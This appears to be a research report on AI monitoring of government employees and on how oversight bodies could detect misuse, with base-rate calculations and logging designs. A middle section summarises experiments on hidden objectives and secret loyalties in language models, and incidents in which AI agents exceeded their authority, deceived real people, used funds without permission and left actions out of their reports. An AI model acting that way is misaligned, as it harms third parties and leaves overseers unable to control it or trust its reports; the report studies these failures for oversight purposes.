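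### Spies, leakers and corrupt officials

Security services also have good reasons to watch their staff, because one employee working for a foreign state can do enormous damage. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* describes a common method, in which an organisation records how people normally use its systems and investigates departures from that, such as an account connecting to unfamiliar files. A valid login is weak evidence that the employee is the one using the account, because an intruder with a stolen password looks the same at first.

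Monitoring how officials use data would flag a linguist who downloads 4,000 files on a country she doesn't cover, whatever she thinks of the minister. Software that reads what officials write also picks up their opinions, so a director could more easily use it against critics.

Police forces also use AI to detect misconduct. London's Metropolitan Police ran a pilot with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, that combined staff records from separate systems. The force cites evidence linking high levels of sickness, absence or overtime to failings in standards and behaviour, according to Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*. Feldman's *Met could expand Palantir AI use after 'hundreds' identified* reports that the software helped to uncover hundreds of officers accused of misconduct, including fraud and abuse of authority for sexual purposes.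 But sickness is a weak proxy for misconduct, because an officer with cancer would show some of the same patterns. The mayor later blocked a £50 million contract between the force and Palantir, and the London Assembly has raised questions about procurement rules in connection with the deal. An elected official outside a security service would find it harder to stop a purchase made from a secret budget.

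A leak inquiry can easily widen to cover other conduct. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced an investigation of the intelligence agencies' classified chat platforms. It was meant to find leakers and also discussions that officials considered obscene or unprofessional, according to Government Executive's *US spy chief probing classified chat rooms to pursue leakers*. The month before, she said she had fired more than 100 officers from 15 agencies over chats about sexual themes and gender transition surgery.

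According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, Gabbard later referred suspected leakers to the Justice Department and called them "deep-state criminals" who wanted to undermine the president's agenda. Such referrals are common after the press publishes secrets. But an official who sees leakers as political opponents may start to suspect other opponents of leaking, and a search for either group would use the same messages.

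### Nine leakers and a thousand false alarms

Leakers are rare, which limits how well any software can find them. Take 100,000 staff, of whom ten are leaking secrets, and a system that catches 90 per cent of leakers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags nine of the ten leakers. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,990 people, or about 1,000. The share of flags that are right is therefore

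9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent,

or fewer than one in 100. For half the flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only nine people, or about one in 11,000.

A second check on everyone flagged would help a lot, provided its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. An interview with a trained investigator might qualify, but a second language model reading the same emails probably wouldn't. The system would also do much better with a common offence. The last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the staff take bribes.

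| Situation | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 leakers, one check | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 leakers, two unrelated checks of equal accuracy | about 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| 2,000 bribe-takers, one check | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |

With one check for leakers, the system flags about 1,009 people, but the investigators may have time for only 50. If they choose at random, there is a 63 per cent chance that they will miss every leaker, so somebody will probably choose whom to investigate on other grounds.

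Suppose 5,000 staff have criticised the director and are no more likely to leak than anyone else. The system will wrongly flag about 50 of them. If the director tells the investigators to start with those 50, every case file will begin with a genuine alert from software working as designed. An inspector who read the files one by one would find nothing wrong. The inspector could detect the bias only by comparing those 50 with the other 959 people on the list, and only if the service had kept their names.

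Repeated scans give the director even more choice over whom to investigate. If the software ran every month and its errors fell on people at random, it would flag about 11 per cent of the honest staff at least once within a year and 45 per cent within five years. Real errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, so the true figures would be lower. But a manager looking for a reason to investigate someone could often find an old flag.

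False alarms waste the time of anyone who wants to catch leakers. They are less of a problem for a director who wants obedient staff, because investigating an innocent person can frighten colleagues as much as investigating a guilty one. If the software looks for disloyalty instead of leaks, nobody can measure its error rate. Whether someone passed on a document is a matter of fact, but whether an email is disloyal depends on who labels the examples.

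### The Director's Initiatives Group

Gabbard set up the Director's Initiatives Group in April 2025. The tasks listed on ODNI's web page, *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*, included investigating the "weaponization" of intelligence, rooting out politicisation, exposing leaks and declassifying documents. The page attributes "full enforcement capabilities" to the group and lists 12 executive orders and other presidential documents. It refers to the group's authority under the United States Code without naming a section.

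The evidence that the group wanted to use AI on staff messages is weaker. On 8 July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the group had sought emails and chat logs from the CIA, the NSA and other agencies, to screen them with AI tools for employees who opposed the administration's agenda. The *Post* relied on unnamed insiders. According to Marcus's *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*, they said that the effort had so far failed and that a combined archive would be a "treasure trove" for foreign spies. A spokesperson for Gabbard disputed the report and said that her team was ending the politicisation of intelligence. The words Marcus quotes leave open whether the group had asked for the messages.

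Two weeks later, six House Democrats sent a letter (Lofgren's office, 2025) asking the acting inspector general for the intelligence agencies to investigate. Their 13 questions covered the group's legal authority, the systems it had entered, any use of Section 702 material, its contractors' software and any action against staff. The letter relies on the *Post*'s article, so it isn't independent confirmation, but full answers would settle most of the dispute.

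In February 2026 Gabbard announced that she had wound down the group and said it had always been temporary. Reuters' *Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (2026) quoted two unnamed sources who said mistakes had contributed to the decision. In one of these, the group had allegedly linked a federal security worker to the pipe bombs planted in Washington on the eve of the 2021 Capitol riot. A spokesperson denied any mistake and said ODNI had a legal duty to pass on a whistleblower's allegation. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had earlier told Reuters he suspected a "witch hunt" for disloyal officers, but gave no specific evidence.

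Congress had required a classified report on the group's leadership, staffing and hiring by January 2026. Gabbard's office missed the deadline but said it would still provide the information. The number and names of the group's officers are classified, according to the Associated Press. Her office said the officers would continue the group's work elsewhere, so closing the group may have changed less than the announcement suggested.

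Gabbard resigned in May, citing her husband's cancer. An unnamed source told Reuters that the White House had pushed her out, partly because of the group's activities, according to Prothom Alo's *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as Trump's top US intelligence official*. If that is true, the group was not simply carrying out the president's wishes.

People who worked for Gabbard say the CIA was watching them. Reason's *Whistleblower Tells Congress the CIA Illegally Spied on White House Officials* (2026) covers the testimony of James Erdman, a CIA officer who had led ODNI's inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. He told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the agency had illegally monitored investigators' computers, phones and contacts with whistleblowers. Raw Story's *'The system won'* (2026) summarises similar claims by former officials, published in the *Daily Mail* in December, including one about a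 tapped phone line. The CIA called the newspaper's allegations "demonstrably false conspiracies".

Nobody has proved these claims. According to the same account, the CIA's director had accused members of Gabbard's team of improperly accessing classified systems. So even if the CIA did record their keystrokes, the recordings alone wouldn't show whether it was obstructing the office that coordinates it or investigating a suspected breach.

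### Warnings and self-censorship

A government can frighten its staff by telling them that AI is monitoring them, whether or not it is. According to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, Trump appointees told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in April 2025 that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to monitor staff. They said the software was searching Microsoft Teams and other programs for language hostile to Trump or Musk. One manager reportedly warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

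Two people described the appointees' remarks, and a third said staff had heard the same thing. Reuters could not confirm that anyone had switched the AI on. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not comment. The EPA said it was looking at AI to improve its administration but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". That statement did not directly address surveillance. Staff who believed the warning would have had reason to be careful even if the software was not running.

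Evidence of fear inside the intelligence agencies is somewhat better, but it doesn't connect the fear to AI. Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, told Reuters that analysts were hesitant to write about controversial subjects (*US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, The Jerusalem Post). He cited a staff survey required by law in which, he said, the workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. Himes is a Democrat preparing to investigate the administration, so the survey itself would be better evidence than his summary.

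Dismissals alone may explain the fear, even if there was no monitoring. In May 2025 Gabbard fired senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the government. Marcus reports that the stated reason was leaking, while AP reports that she fired two top officials that month because she had determined they opposed Trump. If these were the same dismissals, as seems likely, their colleagues couldn't be sure that not leaking would protect their jobs.

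### Zero Trust and the power to resist

In China, some officials seem to have got rid of a system that monitored them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies developed an anti-corruption system that researchers called Zero Trust. It could search more than 150 protected government databases for signs of corruption, such as a sudden rise in savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. It estimated the probability that an official was corrupt and alerted the authorities if that probability passed a threshold.

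China's anti-corruption AI system, Zero Trust, had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, according to Chen's 2019 *South China Morning Post* article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. Most of them kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country's area. One researcher said they had avoided a wider trial so as not to provoke large-scale resistance among officials. Even so, several places had switched the system off, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua. A discipline official in a place that still used it described "enormous pressure".

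One of the researchers suggested that these local governments might be uncomfortable with the technology. None of the governments responded to the newspaper's requests for comment. People who build a system have an obvious interest in saying that it failed because it worked too well. Some officials objected that no law or regulation authorised a computer to search such sensitive databases. The system was also poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, which would be a sensible reason not to rely on it.

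If the researchers were right, officials can defeat monitoring when they control the data or the decision to keep the software. Local leaders had that power, but an analyst whose employer already holds her chat logs doesn't, so this kind of resistance may protect senior people from scrutiny while their staff remain under it. It can also protect the corrupt, which makes it a poor substitute for a legal right to refuse an unlawful order. The American agencies may have resisted similarly, if the *Post*'s sources were right that Gabbard's group had failed to get the agencies' messages.

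Local resistance didn't stop China's wider use of AI against corruption. In March 2025 a discipline commission in Heilongjiang used the language model DeepSeek to find subsidy payments to three dead people, according to Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The national leadership has since pushed for AI checks on public bidding. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that an administrator in Zhejiang was detained in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders. Kam also notes that some prominent officials were accused of both corruption and political disloyalty. Where the same bodies pursue both, they can use corruption found by AI as grounds for removing an official for political reasons.

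### What the reports can and cannot establish

Press reports can reveal a programme before any official admits to it, and careful reporters distinguish what sources said from what they confirmed themselves. But several reports may depend on a single source. Marcus and the lawmakers both relied on the *Post*'s article, and the people who spoke to Reuters about the EPA may all have been repeating what the same appointees said. In February 2026, Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Gabbard and other intelligence chiefs about officials who were "reportedly" in groups pursuing Trump's perceived enemies. Her letter is good evidence of her concern, but it doesn't confirm the reports. Unnamed sources may have good reason to fear retaliation, but they may also want to damage a rival, as both sides of the quarrel between Gabbard's office and the CIA might.

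Official case reports have a different bias, because an agency chooses which cases to publicise. The man in Zhejiang had taken bribes, according to Chinese state television, and the Metropolitan Police can cite hundreds of accused officers. Outsiders can't learn from either result how many innocent people the software flagged or who decided which flags to pursue. Without that information, a list of successes could come from a very accurate system, or from a poor one whose users investigated people they already disliked.

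Internal records could answer more of these questions than further interviews. The day after the Reuters story about the EPA, the watchdog group American Oversight requested documents on DOGE's use of AI to monitor communications. In March 2025, a judge had ordered DOGE to start giving records to a different watchdog, but a month later that group had received none. An inspector or congressional committee with the power to demand documents could ask for the full list of people flagged, the instructions given to the software and the reasons for each investigation.

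## Experiments on hidden objectives, exceeded authority and human deference

Experiments can measure how often an AI system misbehaves under known conditions, which documents and press reports rarely reveal. Recent experiments have examined whether auditors can find an objective hidden in a model, whether AI agents stay within their authority, and whether people correct a machine when it is wrong. None used a working monitoring AI, so applying their results to a security service requires some judgement.

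### Finding a hidden objective

If an auditor finds nothing, the model may be honest, or the auditor may have missed a secret loyalty. Researchers can measure how often auditors miss secrets by training a model to have one and asking people who don't know what it is to audit the model.

Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Red teams trained models with hidden objectives, and blue teams with different kinds of access tried to discover them. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), asking a model directly never worked under realistic access. Methods using sparse autoencoders could recover hidden objectives. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into simpler components that people can try to interpret.

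The outcome of such an exercise may depend on the objective the red team chose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing methods more widely, using 56 models built with one of 14 hidden behaviours each. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary conversations, while others, such as a secret loyalty to one side in geopolitics, may appear only in particular contexts. Many of the models at first disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers gave them further training not to.

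The auditor was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if another AI judged that any of the ten guesses described the hidden behaviour.

The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second AI write many varied openings for the tested model to continue. Tools that examine the model's internal workings did less well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, although they had helped in the earlier exercise, and a tool meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

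One explanation is that the investigator used some tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate clues and still not help, because the investigator seldom used it, couldn't separate the clues from noise or failed to turn them into a guess. *AuditBench* therefore partly measures the skill of its investigator, Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model that newer models have surpassed. A better investigator might find more, although a more capable target might also be better at hiding things.

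The averages also combine very different results for different behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the models, its score for deference rose to 41, while that for animal welfare fell to 37. Excessive deference would be a serious fault in a monitoring AI, because the user might be a director who wants an unlawful search.

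Repeating an audit should help, but it also produces more guesses to test. If each attempt to find the deference had an independent 17 in 64 chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success about 95 per cent of the time, and would produce 100 guesses. In the experiment, a judge who knew the answer picked out the right guess, whereas a real auditor would have to test each one.

In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, outside testing rarely found a secret loyalty unless the testers knew whom it served. Checking the training data worked better.

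All 56 models in *AuditBench* had something to find, and the investigator's instructions told it to look for a planted behaviour. The success rates therefore show how often it missed one, but not how often it would have accused an honest model. They can still give a rough idea of what a clean audit is worth. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. An audit that catches 58 per cent of hidden objectives, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance that the model has one is now

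0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 per cent.

If the audit used chat alone, a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden objective only to 6.7 per cent. For an objective that the audit almost never catches, the chance would stay close to 10 per cent. A clean audit therefore gives some reassurance, but much less than a certificate would suggest.

### Keeping to an assigned task

An AI agent can exceed its authority without a hidden objective, for example by pursuing an ordinary task too persistently. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed this by accident in July 2026.

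AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. Agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations. The table uses the counts in AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August.

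| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

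The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking, so these were not the versions available to the public. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or not to use the internet in this way. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. But the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents acted this way even with the instructions they needed.

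Mythos 5 exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent). This figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and an agent may behave differently if it believes it is in a fictional exercise.

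The clean record of the other five models proves little either, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8 per cent chance of completing nine without incident.

A monitoring AI on a classified network would probably have no open internet access, so it couldn't repeat these actions, but it could still fail in the same way inside an archive. In the hypothetical domestic service, an agent told to find out who leaked a document might open the files of the service's own lawyers because nobody had said those files were off limits. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as people intend, didn't need such a warning.

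AISI also took three days to discover the behaviour, which began on 25 July. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The evaluation had no monitoring of its own to flag or block the actions as they happened, and AISI has said it will add some.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. The decision was based on the company's own tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model also did not accurately report what it had done, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

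Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking for permission and relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. It had become less likely to reduce its effort when a task got difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A security service would face a similar choice, because an agent that stops to ask at every step saves its analysts little time.

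Both accounts draw on the *Wall Street Journal*, and neither gives the number of tests or the failure rate, so outsiders can't compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the models in AISI's report. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of the results, which makes them more believable than a favourable result from the same company would be.

AISI has separately tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where, according to Mint, it was more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A service that switches to a newer model can't assume that it will respect its limits better.

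An agent that exceeds its authority may also fail to report it. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, October 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and omitted the spending from its report. An audit log written by the agent itself could leave out the same kind of action, so a separate system has to keep the log.

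Even good monitoring needs someone to act on its alerts. In another OpenAI case, on 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, according to Mint.

### Whether people correct the machine

Agencies often point out that a human still makes the final decision, but this protects people only if the human notices when the machine is wrong.

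*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how people respond to advice from a machine in a national security task. The study, published in a journal in 2024, involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

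Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. The middle group's higher rate may reflect the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overrate their understanding of it.

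The differences are modest. Because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, these rates measure how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. The survey also compared different people and did not train anyone, so it cannot show how training affects reliance. Still, the results are a reason to check whether a short introductory course on AI makes analysts more careful or only more trusting.

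In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
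|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for a security service because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. In those rounds, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and the public nearly one time in five. The lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent also count rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake.

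Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public did and were much better at the task. The task had only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52 per cent is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the public had answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. Even so, attitudes to the AI giving the advice could have changed a good deal in that time.

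The cadets also rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of rounds is about what one would expect if they had counted all advice. The figures would then include participants who already had the right answer, which the AI confirmed, and so had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

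The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, which the experimenters had set at random. A director who told staff that a faulty system had passed extensive tests might therefore make them less likely to challenge it.

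Errors are probably harder to catch in an analyst's work than in this task. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an analyst who starts from an AI summary has no earlier answer to compare it with. Participants could also see the aircraft, but an analyst seldom sees what the software has ranked low. The experiment didn't test for what psychologists call errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

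Long experience with a reliable system can make people less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Analysts might therefore learn to trust a monitoring AI long before a secret loyalty affects its behavior.

In 2003 two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn trace them partly to errors in automated identification and to an organisation that relied on the automatic settings by default. But telling staff to distrust the machine isn't a good remedy. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under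 extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the participants were cadets who volunteered, rather than serving officers or intelligence analysts, and fewer than half of those invited took part. No public experiment appears to have tested a monitoring AI in use at an intelligence agency, with the agency's own settings, archive and staff. An agency could run a simple experiment by slipping known errors into its analysts' normal work and counting how many they caught. Some agencies may already have done so in secret.

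## How oversight bodies could detect a change of loyalty or purpose

Oversight bodies have only recently begun to examine AI in security services, and most are still finding out which systems exist. The fullest published result comes from New Zealand's Inspector-General. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) summarises a classified review of the country's security service and signals agency. The review found that both had approached AI cautiously, neither letting software make decisions nor relying on its output to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large amounts of data for analysts to examine.

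That is reassuring up to a point, but if analysts read only what the software ranks highly, the agency has relied on the software's output without recording a decision. Horsley also said his "impression" was that staff understood the need to check the machine's work, but the public summary mentions no test of how often they caught its mistakes.

His main criticism was that the agencies had scattered their guidance on AI across their filing systems and that some of their documents described the risks poorly. They have since set up an expert group to build a central list of AI systems and a framework for judging risk. According to Horsley's earlier paper, Australia's inspector-general had reached similar conclusions in May 2024 after looking at six agencies. None of the six let AI act or decide by itself, and the inspector-general recommended making the systems easier to audit.

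Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) told ministers on 27 October 2025 that it was starting a study of AI. The letter announcing its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) says the study will provide a baseline for later reviews and may include independent inspections of some technical systems. meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the letter went to the food inspection and public health agencies as well as the spy services. NSIRA lists the review as in progress and doesn't appear to have published any findings by November 2026.

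The Dutch oversight body, CTIVD, announced an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis in September 2025. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the aim is to get an overview of what the civilian and military services (AIVD and MIVD) use and to estimate the risk to citizens' rights. CTIVD will then decide whether to investigate the lawfulness of these uses. It has also examined how the services filter the data they intercept in bulk, and they accepted its recommendations in 2026. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has defined which uses of AI it oversees. Its inspectors now use a framework to identify them, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

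None of these five overseers has publicly reported that a monitoring AI changed its loyalty or purpose. But their published work has mostly dealt with policies and types of use, and that kind of work would be unlikely to reveal such a change.

### Systems, mandates and changes

An inspector first needs to know which systems the service runs. In 2023, a working group of overseers from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) pointed out that nobody can oversee a tool they don't know about. Horsley adds that agencies had no duty to label analysis that came from AI.

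Canada published a government-wide register of AI projects in 2025. It includes a tool that helps foreign ministry officials search documents, according to Castanet's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security*. A security service would compile its own register and have to keep most of it secret. An inspector could check the register against purchase records, cloud-computing bills and the accounts with permission to read the archive. The register should list functions as well as products, because a list of products alone could have missed the FBI's filter, which was a menu inside a known search tool.

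An inventory can reveal drift if it shows a system in a unit that has no approval to use it. It may also expose a separate tool that someone set up to redirect searches. It can't reveal a secret loyalty, because a disloyal model would have the same entry as a loyal one.

Each system needs a written mandate that names who may change it. Warrants usually won't provide one. In New Zealand, Horsley explains, a warrant authorises the intrusion, such as covert surveillance of a private place, rather than the AI that assists it. The mandate should be specific enough for two lawyers to agree on whether a given search falls within it. An inspector could test a search against "ranking intercepted calls for signs of contact with foreign intelligence officers", but "detecting threats to national security" would permit almost anything.

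NSIRA found that Canada's military has the legal authority to collect public information online for intelligence purposes, but doesn't systematically record which approved operation each collection serves. Global News' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* reports that the military's records don't adequately show that collecting information about Canadians was necessary. All of the collection may have been proper, but an inspector would have trouble telling from these records whether any of it had drifted from the mandate.

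A written mandate helps an inspector identify drift because it gives them something fixed to compare the system's behaviour against. It also helps them identify redirection, unless whoever redirected the system rewrites the mandate to match, so the oversight body should keep its own dated copy. A system with a secret loyalty might comply with its mandate in all but a few cases, and the mandate would not help the inspector find those.

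Because the software will change while its mandate stays the same, the service should record every change to the model, its instructions, its data and its thresholds, with the date, the reason, the person responsible and the number of people under review before and after. In the earlier example, an engineer might see the lowered threshold as only a new setting, but a lawyer reading the record should notice that it put 7,000 more people under review.

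The service has to make these records at the time. CTIVD found that the AIVD had taken four years to record that it had shared personal data with another government body. By then the people involved may have moved on or forgotten why they shared the data.

A change record is probably the best source on drift that comes from maintenance, because an inspector can use it to assess the combined effect of small edits that each looked harmless. It will also show who redirected the system and when, if that person followed the normal procedure. Software under the overseer's control could detect unrecorded changes by taking a digital fingerprint of the model and its settings every night and comparing it with the record. Neither method would detect a feedback loop, which shifts the rankings without anyone editing anything, or a secret loyalty that the supplier had trained into the model before delivery.

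### Logs that the service can't edit

The NSA kept its watch-list reports out of its ordinary files, and a modern service could do something similar by deleting entries from its audit log. The system could prevent this by sending every entry to the oversight body's own server as the search happens. Each entry would have a number and a short code computed from the previous entry. If anyone later deleted or altered an entry, the numbers or codes would no longer match, and the inspector could see where.

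American law gives the inspector general for the whole intelligence community "direct access" to the information he needs, but in practice his office has no technical access to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), it must often get records through units that may be closely associated with, or led by, the people under investigation. The office acknowledges that this creates opportunities for concealment. CTIVD has direct access to the Dutch services' systems, and its investigators often examine policies and recorded communications there themselves. They don't need an intermediary, but they can see only what the services have kept.

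A complete copy of the log doesn't reveal searches that the software never logged. To find those, the inspector needs a second count from another part of the system. Suppose the archive's storage software counts 1.2 million messages opened in a month, while the logged queries account for only 1 million. The other 200,000 might have a harmless explanation, such as a backup, but someone would have to account for them. A check like this could have alerted auditors to the FBI's filter even if they didn't know that the menu existed.

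Logs kept outside the service are most useful against insiders who redirect a system and would otherwise erase the traces. They also give inspectors the figures they need to detect drift. They would reveal little about a secret loyalty unless they also recorded how the system ranked its results, because a model can rank one politician's calls so low that analysts are unlikely to see them, even if nobody makes an improper query.

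### How many queries to check

Suppose a service logs 100,000 queries a year and 100 of them are improper, or one in 1,000. An inspector picks n queries at random and reads each one closely. The chance of finding at least one improper query is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

With 1,000 queries, the chance is 63 per cent, so more than a third of such inspections would find nothing wrong. The inspector needs about 3,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance. The table shows results under other assumptions.

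| What the inspector reads | Chance of finding an improper query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random queries | 63% |
| 3,000 random queries | 95% |
| 1,000 random queries, recognising an improper one only half the time | 39% |
| All 4,000 queries from ten random working days, when the improper ones were all made on one day | 4% |
| 120 random queries from 2,000 on political subjects, of which 50 are improper | 95% |
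| Any number, when the improper queries are not in the log | 0% |

The third row is probably the most realistic for a typical inspection, because the analyst who makes a query also writes the reason for it. Reading every query from selected days works poorly if the abuse happened in a short burst. The same number of queries, 4,000, chosen individually from across the year, would have had a 98 per cent chance of including an improper one.

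The inspector can save a lot of work by choosing where to look, as in the fifth row, but this works only if the inspector guesses correctly where the misuse is. An inspector who checked only searches on political subjects could miss an official who was looking up his former wife. A sensible plan would divide the effort between the riskiest searches and a random sample of all searches.

Some European overseers already take samples. CTIVD takes them in the services' systems at least twice a year to check how the services decide whether to report unknown software flaws or keep them secret for their own use. Switzerland's overseer sampled the orders that the federal intelligence service gives its own collectors and partners, according to the summary of AB-ND's *Abwehr des gewalttätigen Linksextremismus* (2025). When overseers publish the size of a sample, outsiders can judge how reassuring a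 clean result is. For example, if a check of 3,000 randomly chosen queries finds none improper, the true rate of improper queries could still be almost one in 1,000.

### Comparing targets with the mandate

A sample of queries can reveal breaches, but drift may consist of thousands of searches that each look acceptable. An inspector looking for drift should also count how many people the system selects from each group and for each purpose, and compare the counts from one quarter to the next.

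CTIVD did part of this for a parliamentary inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic. It checked whether the Dutch services had investigated people for criticising the government's coronavirus policy between March 2020 and April 2022. In a report published in February 2026, it found that criticism alone had never been the reason. In every case it examined, the services had grounds to suspect a danger, for example because the person's conduct was aimed at violence or spreading hatred. This is a good way to test for political misuse because it starts with the group that such misuse might have harmed. It can't show whether the services overlooked equally dangerous people who supported the policy.

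AB-ND reviewed the Swiss service's work on violent right-wing extremism in 2021 and on violent left-wing extremism in 2025. An inspector who applied the same test to both kinds of extremist at the same time could find out whether the service needed less evidence to investigate one than the other.

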